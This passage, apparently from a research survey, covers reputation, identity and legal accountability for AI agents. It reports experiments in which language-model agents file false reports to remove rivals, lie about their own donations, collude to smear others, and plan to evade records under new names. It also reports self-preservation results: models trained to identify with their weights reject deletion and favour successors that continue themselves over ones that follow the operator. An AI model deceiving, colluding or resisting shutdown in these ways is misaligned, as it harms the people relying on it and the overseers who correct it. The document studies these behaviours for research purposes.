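Arbel and colleagues also think that holding operators responsible is not enough, but for a different reason. Even a careful operator can't foresee or check every decision an agent makes, and there would be little point in delegating if it had to. They compare the agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. The law may sometimes hold Walmart liable, but it also needs to be able to punish the employee, who could have prevented the crime by not committing it. They want the law to be able to act on AI agents too, which requires telling the agents apart.

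They divide this problem into "thin" identity, which links an agent's acts to a human, and "thick" identity, which sorts models, copies and sub-agents into units that each pursue a coherent set of goals. They illustrate thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If both are happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did, and only punishing both will work. Two copies of Tally could resemble either version of the twins, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

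The paper proposes a legal form that makes it unnecessary to find out. An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners would have to identify themselves. An AI system with the company's master key could act for it and issue limited permissions to other agents. For example, it might allow one agent only to read invoices and another to spend up to $100. A bank would check the permission without needing to know which model was using it. If Tally were an A-corp, the florist's diverted payment would carry a digital signature that investigators could trace to the company and its owners.

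Anything an agent did with a valid permission would count as the company's own act, so the company couldn't blame a rogue sub-agent. Arbel and colleagues argue that this would make the AI systems in charge careful about sharing authority. Whatever their goals, they need money and computing power to achieve them, and a court could take both away. A company that gave broad permissions to agents with conflicting goals would waste its assets and fail. Each surviving company would eventually behave like a single agent with stable goals.

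A reputation can attach to a company of this kind because the company would keep the same debts, contracts and history even if its owners replaced every model it uses. Clients would know that the company would have to pay if the latest model failed them, even though they wouldn't know whether that model was any good.

The proposal doesn't get rid of disposable identities, though, because people can abandon companies too. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so owners would normally risk only what they had invested, although courts could hold them liable for more in cases such as fraud or inadequate capital. They expect the costs of registration and capital to stop operators from creating a company for every copy. As with stakes, deterrence depends on the amount at risk. The possible loss of a company with $2,000 in assets and little future business would do little to deter a $9,000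 theft.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) compare agents that clone themselves to escape sanctions with "phoenix companies", which people set up to avoid an old company's liabilities. They argue that institutions must rebuild the "identity friction" that people get from having a body and social ties. For example, new agents could inherit the reputation of whoever created them, or start on probation if their operator was under sanctions.

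The claim that well-run companies would survive also needs qualifying, because competition removes companies that lose money, and those may not be the ones that harm others. A bookkeeping company that stole rarely and carefully could outlast its honest rivals if victims couldn't show what had happened.

Some lawyers oppose the idea, including LoPucki (2018), who argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that legal entities without human controllers greatly increase the threat from AI. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would help prevent misconduct by linking AI systems to known owners and to assets that courts could seize. They also think the law will eventually have to make registration compulsory, because some agents would lie about their identity and some customers would prefer not to ask about it.

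In May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create a related type of company, the "automated company", which would be liable for damage that its AI systems cause. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib object in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the bill lacks registries, keys and disclosure of owners, so victims might be unable to find out which company to sue. Reports differ on how much human involvement the original bill required. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reported in July that each company would need a human administrator, while iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial* cited an analysis that the text would let AI agents serve as directors. In August the leader of the government's bloc in the Senate said it wanted to require responsible humans,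 and iProfesional described the bill as still under debate.

### Identity as a design choice

Douglas and colleagues (2026) treat an AI system's identity as something designers can choose. A system could identify with one running copy, its weights, its persona, or the whole combination of model, tools and memory. According to Hu and colleagues' summary of the work, changing what a system identified with affected its behaviour as much as changing its goals did. Douglas and colleagues therefore want developers to help AI systems form coherent and cooperative ideas of themselves. Hu and colleagues reply that even a coherent persona is still only a persona on top of weights that can't learn from experience.

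The choice could still affect how well reputation works. A copy of Tally that stops after one job has nothing to gain from a good record, unless it regards the account's future as its own. If designers could give every copy that attitude, even short-lived copies would have a reason to protect the record. But an operator could remove the attitude by editing the instructions, so clients could rely on it only if they could check that it was still there.

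Philosophers have suggested many other boundaries. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways to think of an AI self, as weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage, a character or a whole system in its setting. It also describes an account in which two AI systems of the same kind count as the same if they are equally trustworthy in the same contexts, whatever they physically run on. On that account, a good reputation would follow the agent by definition, but the florist would have to know how trustworthy the new Tally was before knowing whether the old ratings applied to it.

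Leibo and colleagues ask which identity it would be useful to give an AI system, rather than what the system really is. Their precedent is maritime law. If a ship causes damage and its owner is out of reach, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the victims, without anyone having to believe the ship is conscious. A court could seize the funds of an ownerless agent in the same way.

### Which record survives each objection

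Usefulness is also a good test for choosing what a record should attach to, and the answer depends on the objection.

| Objection | Record that survives | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the parts behind a name | Configuration, operator | Clients learn when the build changes |
| The persona varies with instructions and context | Configuration | The record covers many similar jobs |
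| The agent forgets and can't suffer | Configuration to inform, operator to deter | The operator expects future income |
| A new name is free | Operator | Someone has verified who the operator is |
| An outsider clones a trusted agent | Registered identity, operator | Clients check the key and ignore the resemblance |
| Delegation chains are long | Operator | Each firm's record suffers when its subcontractors fail |
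| The agent has no owner | Registered identity | The identity holds assets that someone can seize |

The instance doesn't appear in the table because its record loses most of its value when the copy stops. Each of the other three is open to at least one objection. The florist's complaint should therefore go on the record of Tally's build, to warn everyone who uses that build, and on the operator's record, to give the operator a reason to fix it. The account name can still link the two records, provided that the marketplace notes which build was running on the day of the payment.

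## Experiments: reputation, gossip and norms among language-model agents

A record of Tally's conduct gives it a reason to behave well only if other agents read the record and treat Tally differently because of it. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether language models do this, using games in which a player must give up some of its own payoff to help a partner. Cooperation usually rises sharply once agents can learn how the others have behaved. But agents in these experiments keep their names, so one that cheats can't escape its record by taking a new name.

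### An early experiment across generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents played a version of the donation game for 12 rounds. Each agent started with 10 units, and a recipient got twice what the donor gave up. Donors could see the recipient's recent behavior. No two agents met twice, so only third parties could reward a generous donor.

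After each game, the six agents with the most units moved on to the next one, and six new agents replaced the others. The newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The researchers ran ten such generations to imitate how users and companies replace agents that perform badly.

Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up with significantly more units than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than groups of GPT-4o agents. Over the generations, the Claude agents' strategies for punishing free riders became more elaborate. Some of these strategies depended on how a recipient's past partners had behaved, much as the standing rule requires. GPT-4o agents became less trusting. When agents could also spend units to punish others, only the Claude groups benefited.

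Results varied between runs with the same model, so a group's success partly depended on the strategies its first members happened to write. The main comparison was between models, so it can't show how much of the cooperation came from visible records rather than a general willingness to share.

### Reputation with a choice of partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with and without reputations. ("MASs" are multi-agent systems, and this is a different group from the one that built LR2.) Their system, RepuNet, ran 20 agents on GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner and gives it a score from −1 to 1. It also describes how others probably see it, which is called its self-reputation. If the encounter pleased or annoyed the agent, it can gossip about its partner to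 another agent, who then updates its own opinion. Finally, each agent decides whether to keep its partner for future encounters.

The agents faced three dilemmas. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The second was a voluntary programme to save energy, which helped everyone but inconvenienced those who joined. In the third, an agent received money to invest and could break its promise about sharing the returns. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

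| What agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only two to four percentage points to what agents achieved from their own dealings. The 20 agents met repeatedly, so they probably learned most of what they needed from first-hand experience. Gossip was also a poor source of warnings. In the energy programme about 90% of it was positive, much like the eBay ratings in the first section. Agents still isolated defectors, because those that had dealt with a defector cut ties with it.

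Ren and colleagues made some of the agents prosocial from the start, so cooperative partners were always available. They also removed self-reputation and opinions of others together, which makes the large effect hard to explain. Agents may have behaved well because they expected partners to leave them if they behaved badly. But a model may also behave better because its context contains a paragraph it has just written about its own good reputation.

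### Gossip among self-interested agents

*Talk Judge Cooperate* tests whether reputation works without prosocial agents and without repeated dealings. An earlier section covered its theory. For the experiments, Zhu and colleagues built a system called ALIGN, which gives each agent one of three roles in every interaction. The actor chooses an action, the witness sees it, and everyone else is the audience. The audience learns of the action only from the witness's public message.

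In the donation game, the donor is the actor and the recipient is the witness. The recipient picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical) and writes up to 150 words about the donor. The message stays in a public log. Before its next decision, every agent reads the log and its memory of its own dealings.

Each game had nine agents and lasted 36 rounds, just enough for every pair to meet once. Each agent decided only four times whether to help. Helping cost 1 and gave the recipient 5. The prompts described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. The researchers told agents in one version that the game would end after 36 rounds and in another that it would continue indefinitely, but they stopped both versions after 36 rounds.

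The researchers tested eight models, five times each. All the agents in a game ran on the same model. The table shows how often donors helped. The discount factor γ was 0.99 in every column except the last, so agents had reason to care about the future.

| Model | No gossip, no announced end | Gossip, no announced end | Gossip, announced end | Gossip, no announced end, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
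| *Theory for self-interested agents* | *0%* | *Up to 100%* | *0%* | *0%* |
| **Chat models** | | | | |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
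| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |

When no end was announced, gossip raised the average across the eight models from about 6% to about 86%, without a central judge or a scoring formula.

Earlier research suggested that models trained to reason step by step cooperate less than ordinary chat models. Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models are instead more sensitive to incentives. Consistent with this, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner always helped when a good reputation was valuable and never helped when theory predicts defection. GPT-4o Mini helped almost everyone whenever there was gossip, even when it had nothing to gain.

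The two groups differ less neatly than this pair suggests. Kimi-K2-Instruct helped half the time when γ was 0.1, although a self-interested agent in this game needs a γ of at least 0.2 to have a reason to help. DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat came closer to the theory than Kimi did. Two strong reasoners, DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini, differed most clearly from the other models.

Reputation can deter an agent that follows incentives this closely, but such an agent is also the most likely to cheat once it finds a way to escape its record.

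### How far the effect of gossip extends

A model that seems to respond to reputation in one setting may hardly do so in another. In a game where both partners chose at the same time, with five agents and ten rounds, DeepSeek Reasoner again cooperated every time. LLaMA 4 Maverick cooperated only 17% of the time, compared with 94% in the previous game, even though cooperation could again benefit agents in the long run.

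The researchers also built a market with six sellers and six buyers. Sellers chose whether to make good or bad products, and buyers could order a cheap standard version or an expensive customised one, which was the better deal only if the product was good. When buyers could post reviews, the share of good products from DeepSeek Reasoner's sellers rose from 11% to 99%, and the share of customised orders rose from 8% to 95%.

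With o4-mini, sellers made good products about 82% of the time without reviews and 83% with them, but customised orders rose from 27% to 72%. The reviews hardly changed what sellers did, but they seem to have let buyers rely on sellers. The first section described this difference between informing partners and deterring misconduct.

To test whether the wording of gossip matters, Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. When the prompt didn't explain the digits, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98% to 20%. The simple learning agents of Anastassacos and colleagues had the same difficulty agreeing on which label was the good one. When the prompt defined 1 as approval and 0 as a warning, o4-mini's cooperation recovered to 99%, so it needed only a shared code. Some weaker models did better with full messages. Qwen3's cooperation, for example, was 69% with messages and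 36% with digits, but its results varied so much between runs that the size of the gap is uncertain.

The prompts included some reasoning that the agents would otherwise have had to do themselves. They said that the recipient would publish a message, that the log was permanent, and that other agents might act on it. They also explained how to work out an equilibrium. Leaving out that explanation made little difference to the strongest models, but it lowered LLaMA 4 Maverick from 94% to 58% and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 60% to 91%. Agents in a real market aren't reminded that their next client will read the reviews. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's models may need less help.

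### Free riders, colluders and liars

Zhu and colleagues then added agents designed to exploit the others. One always defected and never posted a message. The others helped it less and less as criticism of it accumulated in the log. Reasoning models criticised it more harshly than chat models did.

In a harder test, two attackers always defected, praised each other, and posted false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers. Capable agents compared the public messages with their own experience and discounted accusations that didn't match it. This is encouraging, but each attacker had only one account. Tally's operator could add a hundred more accounts to praise Tally, and the ordinary agents would have first-hand knowledge of very few of them.

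Ordinary agents sometimes posted false messages too. After one donor refused to help, a Gemini agent thanked the donor for cooperating. A Qwen agent received help and then condemned the donor for defecting. Agents that reported defections accurately often did so mildly. In the game with simultaneous choices, only about 43% of reasoning models' messages about defections and 38% of chat models' had a negative tone. Cooperation in the main game persisted despite these messages, perhaps because readers could check several against each other.

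Letting donors publish their own accounts did more damage. A donor could now refuse to help and claim that it had helped, although the recipient still posted its own message.

| Model | Helped, recipients' messages only | Helped, donors also report | Honest donor reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
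| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 36% |

Cooperation largely collapsed in three of the eight models, though the paper presents the result as a sign of robustness because most models kept cooperating. One Qwen agent reasoned that lying was worth the risk in the first round because, with no history, conflicting reports would leave others uncertain. The agents did worse in the long run because they all lied. A marketplace that publishes agents' descriptions of their own work next to clients' reviews could lead agents to make the same mistake.

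### How far gossip should travel

ALIGN's log reaches every agent, whereas *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) varied how far gossip spread. Its agents were small reinforcement-learning programs, not language models. Each formed opinions of the agents it could see, then averaged them with the opinions held by other agents within a set distance.

In a prisoner's dilemma, 15 agents split into random groups of five for each of 1,000 rounds. Over ten runs, agents with reputations cooperated about 95% of the time, and agents without them learned to defect. How widely gossip spread made little difference, probably because each agent saw four others every round and soon knew most of the population.

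How widely gossip spread mattered more in a game called Harvest. Ten agents gathered apples, which regrew only where some remained, and could temporarily knock each other out of play. Agents without reputations stripped the orchard and ended up with about 50 apples each. With reputations they gathered more than 110, and wider gossip brought more apples and more consistent restraint. But the outcome was also least equal when everyone shared opinions. Wu and Silva suggest that everyone could recognise an agent with a bad reputation and kept knocking it out, which left it little chance to recover. Local gossip kept most of the benefit without this problem. An agent that everyone keeps knocking out would also have the most to gain from a new name.

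Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation to the reward it learned from, which gave the agents a built-in incentive to keep a good reputation. Defecting in this prisoner's dilemma gains an agent one point per round, while falling from the best reputation to the worst loses it two. Cooperating could therefore earn more reward even if other agents treated a disreputable agent no differently. Opinions were not fully private even in the version without gossip, because the reward still used the average of all agents' opinions. Every agent reported its opinions truthfully.

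### When a report can remove a competitor

Agents that compete have a reason to lie. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied agents that can report each other for breaking rules, where a report can get a competitor removed. In one simulation, marketing agents competed for votes from simulated social media users under rules against deceptive claims. In another, chatbots competed to give the answer users preferred. In the third, fishing agents shared a lake whose stock could collapse. The simulations had 4 to 64 agents and lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers ran each setting eight times.

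Half the agents in each game were "bad". The researchers made some of them by training a model, Qwen3-Next, on harmful advice and insecure code, but nothing about marketing, fishing or false reports. They made others with prompts, which ranged from instructions to win at all costs to explicit instructions to abuse the reporting system. The good agents had either training on sound advice and secure code or a friendly prompt.

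Under the simplest system, any report removed its target at once. The bad agents broke the rules more often, and in the marketing and chatbot games they also filed many false reports. Some wrote in their reasoning that reports were a way to eliminate competitors. As a result, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

In the fishing game, the same trained agents mostly told the truth. A marketing agent gains when any competitor is removed, honest or not, whereas a fishing agent gains most when whoever is overfishing is removed. The agents' honesty thus depended partly on what they stood to gain. Agents with aggressive prompts filed so many false reports in the fishing game that most of the population was gone within three rounds.

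### Giving reporters a reputation

Ye and Steinhardt tested four stronger systems, each of which uses a small language model to check whether the accused agent broke a rule. The table gives each system's lowest and highest scores across 12 combinations of game and type of bad agent. The score measures how well a system removed bad agents while sparing good ones. A system that removed agents at random would score 1.

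| System | What follows from a report | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The accused agent leaves | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | The accused leaves if the check confirms the report | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | As above, but the reporter leaves if the check rejects the report | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | Reports from unreliable reporters count for less | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | As above, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 |

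Backfire worked very well against agents that lied constantly. In one setting with trained bad agents, it did worse than removing agents at random, because it also expelled good agents that had made an honest mistake or that the checker had wrongly overruled.

RepVote gives each reporter a reliability score of (2 + v)/(3 + v + f), where v is the number of its reports that the checker has confirmed and f the number it has rejected. A newcomer therefore starts at 2/3. When an agent reports another, the reporter's score is added to the suspicion against the accused, and a check takes place once suspicion reaches 2/3. A single report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check, but a report from an agent with one rejected report and no confirmed ones adds only 1/2, which is not enough by itself.

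An agent can exploit this scoring by mixing true and false reports. After four of each, its score is still 6/11, or 0.55, and it never falls much below 0.5 if the agent continues this way. EscRepVote makes each false report count more than the last. If the four false reports count as three, six, nine and twelve, the same agent's score falls to 6/37, or 0.16, and continues to fall as the pattern repeats.

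EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Other systems did better in particular games, so its advantage is reliability. People running a marketplace would probably prefer it if they didn't know what kind of cheats to expect. The tests didn't include attackers who tried to fool the checking model, which a determined operator would surely try.

### Language models as judges of conduct

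Gossip and reports both depend on a norm that defines bad conduct. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models whether a person who had helped or refused to help somebody was good or bad. They wrote 43,200 cases that varied the people's names, the kind of help and the recipient's reputation.

Almost all the models rated helping a good recipient as good and refusing one as bad. Their ratings differed for bad recipients, as do the norms in the theory section. Most rated helping a bad recipient as good but varied on whether refusing one was acceptable, which puts them somewhere between image scoring and simple standing. In most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, which requires donors to refuse bad recipients.

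The researchers then calculated how much a population would cooperate if everyone in it adopted each norm. Their model had 100 players, a benefit five times the cost, and occasional errors. With a shared public record, cooperation was about 96% under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning.

When players instead kept private opinions, Llama 3.3 70B's norm, which had been the best of those compared, produced almost no cooperation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's image-scoring norm produced only moderate cooperation, but held up much better without a shared record. This matches the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, in which stern judging broke down once observers disagreed. A marketplace that uses a language model to judge complaints would therefore have to choose its model and its method of sharing verdicts together.

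Prompts can change a model's norm. When Pires and colleagues told the models they tested to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring and condemned refusals more readily, including justified refusals to help a cheat. This shift helps cooperation if opinions are private, but with a public record it produces less cooperation than simple standing.

Nearly all the models also judged donors partly by gender and by the cultural background their names suggested, though the kind of help involved had a larger effect. These cases concerned people, and a model might judge AI agents differently. If names have a similar effect on how models judge agents, an operator that can choose its agent's name could gain an advantage before the agent has done any work.

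### Every agent keeps its name

When comparing these experiments with a market for agents like Tally, it helps to know whether a cheat could leave and come back, and whether anyone ran several copies of the same agent.

| Experiment | Could an agent leave and return under a new name? | Were there copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | No. The poorest half left for good after each game | Agents shared a model, and newcomers read survivors' strategies |
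| Ren and colleagues | No. Others could only cut ties with it | Agents shared a model |
| *Talk Judge Cooperate* | No | Agents in a game shared a model, and two attackers worked together |
| Wu and Silva | No | Agents shared a design but learned separately |
| Ye and Steinhardt | No. A removed agent earned nothing more | Bad agents in a game shared a model, but competed with each other |
| Pires and colleagues | No | None, since the cases were about people |

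Agents that share a model are copies in a narrow sense, but in these experiments each had its own name and payoff and gained nothing from another's success. Tally's operator, by contrast, profits from every copy it runs, so one copy can take the blame while the others keep operating. The two colluding attackers in ALIGN came closest to this arrangement, but they could not add or replace accounts.

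The setup in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) makes reputation easier still. GPT-5.1 agents play repeated games of Avalon, which involves hidden traitors, and remember named players from one game to the next. At the end of each game, everyone learns who the traitors were.

The market simulated by Lei and colleagues comes closest to an exception. Most sellers, when questioned, showed an intention to return under a new identity, but the simulation gave them no way to take a new name. It could delay ratings, so that every seller began with a period when nobody could see its record. A cheating seller would get another such period each time it took a new name.

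These experiments are good evidence that language models can read a record, pass it on and act on it. But the researchers had already removed the hardest problem for reputation, which is that an operator can discard a record, so the experiments don't show that records would restrain such an operator.

The following guesses are this reference's own inferences from the results. DeepSeek Reasoner's agents helped in every round with gossip, including the first, when nobody had a record. Since they would help strangers, a defector that took a new name each time it refused to help might have kept receiving help. Or the agents might have become suspicious of blank records once everybody else had a long one, and refused to help newcomers until the newcomers had helped others, as in Friedman and Resnick's model.

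A reporter could easily escape a low EscRepVote score by taking a new name. With the penalties in the example above, a reporter with three false reports and no true ones has a score of 2/21. It would have to file seven more reports to trigger a check by itself, but only one under a new name. An operator with many copies could start with many new names.

The games with a low discount factor are also relevant to short-lived identities because, as the theory section showed, an identity that may not survive to the next round has the same effect on incentives as a lower γ. An agent with a γ of 0.99 and a name that has a 10% chance of lasting each round has about the same reason to protect its record as one with a γ of 0.1 and a permanent name. When γ was 0.1, DeepSeek Reasoner helped 0% of the time and o4-mini 1%. If they reason about short-lived names as they did about discounting, they would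 stop cooperating when names don't last. GPT-4o Mini would probably go on helping everyone, including the cheats.

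## Experiments: whether agents stay the same and how they treat their copies

Tally's record of past jobs helps a client only if it predicts how well Tally will do the next one. The threat of a bad record can deter Tally itself, as opposed to its operator, only if Tally acts as if the prospects of later copies matter. The games in the previous section couldn't test either condition, because each agent kept one model and one name throughout. Other experiments have examined both, mostly with simulated agents and hypothetical choices.

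### Five measures of a stable identity

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, proposed five scores from 0 to 1 for how well an agent keeps its identity.

| Measure | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Start the agent repeatedly from the same instructions and ask who it is | Share of answers close enough to a reference description |
| Continuity | Tell the agent its ID is 2934, then ask for the ID three steps later | Share of such questions it answers correctly |
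| Consistency | Ask the same question in several wordings | Share of pairs of answers that agree |
| Persistence | Ask about its identity and goals in successive sessions | How little the answers change between sessions |
| Recovery | Give it a misleading instruction, then correct it | Share of the resulting change that the correction undoes |

Suppose a client asks Tally in four different wordings whether an invoice is overdue, and three of the answers agree. Four answers make six pairs, and three of those pairs agree, so the one differing answer lowers Tally's consistency from 1 to 0.5.

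The persistence formula is flawed because it divides each change between sessions by the largest change between any two sessions. If there are only two sessions, it divides the change by itself, so the score is close to 0 whether the agent reworded one phrase or adopted a new purpose.

Perrier and Bennett ran five experiments, each built around one of the measures.

| Focus of experiment | Identifiability | Continuity | Consistency | Persistence | Recovery |
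|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistency | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persistence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recovery | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The zeros for identifiability come from a single small model, GPT-4o mini, which also helped to mark the answers. An answer scores zero unless it falls within a fixed distance of the reference description, so an answer just outside that distance scores the same as a wrong name. Perrier and Bennett conclude that the agent failed to state its name and role reliably, but they add that this doesn't mean it had no identity, and that a later version of the measure could be less strict.

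The agents also did a planning task, which is closer to what a client pays for. Some planned well despite scoring 0 for identifiability, particularly when they had tools. Clients may therefore learn little about the quality of an agent's work from its description of itself.

### Knowing a rule and following it

In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) tested this difference with a benchmark called PAI-Bench. They wrote 16 fictional profiles, each with a name, a "parent" agent, a mission, values, working habits and rules about who may change the profile. They put each profile in a file that the agent loads at the start of every conversation, then gave 32 test items to each of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol.

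In all 48 combinations of profile and model, the agent correctly gave its name and its parent's name when asked directly. When it described itself freely, it gave its full name in only 14 combinations and named its parent in only one. In a follow-up with eight profiles, explicitly asking for each fact raised the number of self-descriptions that contained all three key identifiers from none to seven.

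The behavioural questions matter more for reputation, because an agent that can recite a rule against paying unverified accounts may still pay one. The questions offered several lawful actions, and the right choice depended on the profile's values. Some profiles came in pairs with opposite right answers, so an agent couldn't succeed on both by ignoring its profile. Luna and Terra scored between 56% and 66%, and Sol scored about 80%. Scores for resisting false records, role-play and malicious instructions ranged from 53% to 70%.

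These percentages depend heavily on the judge. A second AI model regraded half of the answers and gave the same grade as the first only 48% of the time, and its overall average was 12.5 points lower. Zhao and Zhao collected only one answer per question in each condition. They also never changed the model behind a running agent, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a profile keeps an agent's behavior consistent through an update.

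### Repeated runs, new versions and last rounds

Even without an update, an agent can do the same task differently from one run to the next. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared repeated runs of identical tasks. Claude varied least, followed by GPT-5, Gemini and Llama, and the order was the same for answering questions and for repairing software. A model's consistency in one kind of work may therefore help predict its consistency in another.

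Disagreement between runs also predicted failure better than the model's stated confidence did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, disagreement scored 0.65 to 0.74 and stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55. A client could run Tally three times on a large invoice and hold the payment if the results differ.

Updates can change behavior far more. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6%. Cooperation rose among Google's models, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Model size seems to explain part of the drop among OpenAI's models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. But if an operator moved an agent from one small model to the next, the agent's record could still become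 badly misleading.

The 25 models differed much less in games that tested coordination or strategic reasoning. Ratings for competence may therefore stay more accurate after an update than ratings for fairness.

Past conduct can also mislead when the agent has not changed, most of all when the agent knows it has no future business to lose. In games with ten rounds and an announced end, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time in each round through the ninth, then never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Someone who watched only the first nine rounds would have had little warning of that difference.

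### Telling a model what it is

Whether an agent has a future to lose depends partly on what it counts as itself. Douglas and colleagues, who treat identity as a design choice, tested this by changing the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, telling it, for instance, that it was one running instance, a set of weights or a persona. They measured its behaviour in a test for misalignment and asked which identity it preferred. Changing a model's identity could alter its behaviour as much as changing its goals. They also showed that a persona created by training could direct its own copying into fresh weights.

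Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on 1,200 questions and answers for each idea of what "I" means, instead of giving the models instructions. The answers defined the self and when it would end, but expressed no wishes or values. Even so, models trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to delete those weights.

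The researchers then asked the models about an identical copy running elsewhere. The table gives the average percentage across the five models.

| What "I" means | Calls an identical copy "me" | Accepts shutdown if the copy takes over | Accepts shutdown if an unrelated model takes over | Approves making an extra copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | <1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
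| Model family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |
| This running instance | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

A marketplace that bans one copy of Tally would therefore threaten a model that identifies with its running instance, but it would barely threaten a model that identifies with its weights, as long as the operator can start another copy. To threaten a model that identifies with its weights, the marketplace would have to ban the whole build.

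Hao and Ho used hypothetical multiple-choice questions to ask the models how they would configure a more capable successor. Untrained models chose to make it follow the operator 96% of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so less than half the time, and on average they chose slightly more often to make it a continuation of themselves. No model copied itself or built anything.

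### Earning credits and giving them away

A model that helps a copy of itself may care about the copy, or may expect to gain from helping. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) describes an experiment designed to tell these motives apart. The paper's example of behaviour that needs explaining is a 2026 security incident in which similar OpenAI agents cooperated, sometimes reducing their own chances of success.

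In the simulation, each model earns credits by doing tasks and pays 10 credits per round for its upkeep. If its balance falls below zero, it shuts down for good. The model chooses between two packages of tasks, and its choice also determines what another model earns.

For example, a model with 9 credits can take a package that pays it 1 credit and the other model nothing. It then ends the round with a balance of 0 and survives. If it takes the alternative, which pays it nothing and the other model 10,000 credits, its balance falls to −1 and it shuts down.

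The researchers varied three things:

- **Payoffs.** Besides credits, models could give up tasks they preferred. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, tended to choose labelling data over tutoring. Credits might help a partner repay a favour, but a pleasant task probably won't, so giving one up is better evidence of concern for the partner.
- **Information.** Some prompts said that the partner would never learn of the choice, while others said that all future partners could see it. If a model is generous only in public, it is probably protecting its reputation.
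- **The partner.** Prompts described the other model as the chooser's "continuation", a "fork" of it, another instance with a different history, or a different model. Continuations and forks had the same weights and the same context, so they were equally useful as partners. If a model treats them differently, usefulness can't be the reason.

In a third version of the information, models read that they were in an evaluation and that their score would be their average credits over many runs. Here a model that expected copies to reason as it did could gain by cooperating with them.

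| Setting | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM 5.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner never learns of the choice | Values credits equally for itself and a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals, but less for others | Shows some concern for every partner, including about shutdown | Values nearly every partner's credits as much as its own |
| Future partners can see the choice | Gives away more credits and preferred tasks | Gives more to less similar models | Hardly changes |
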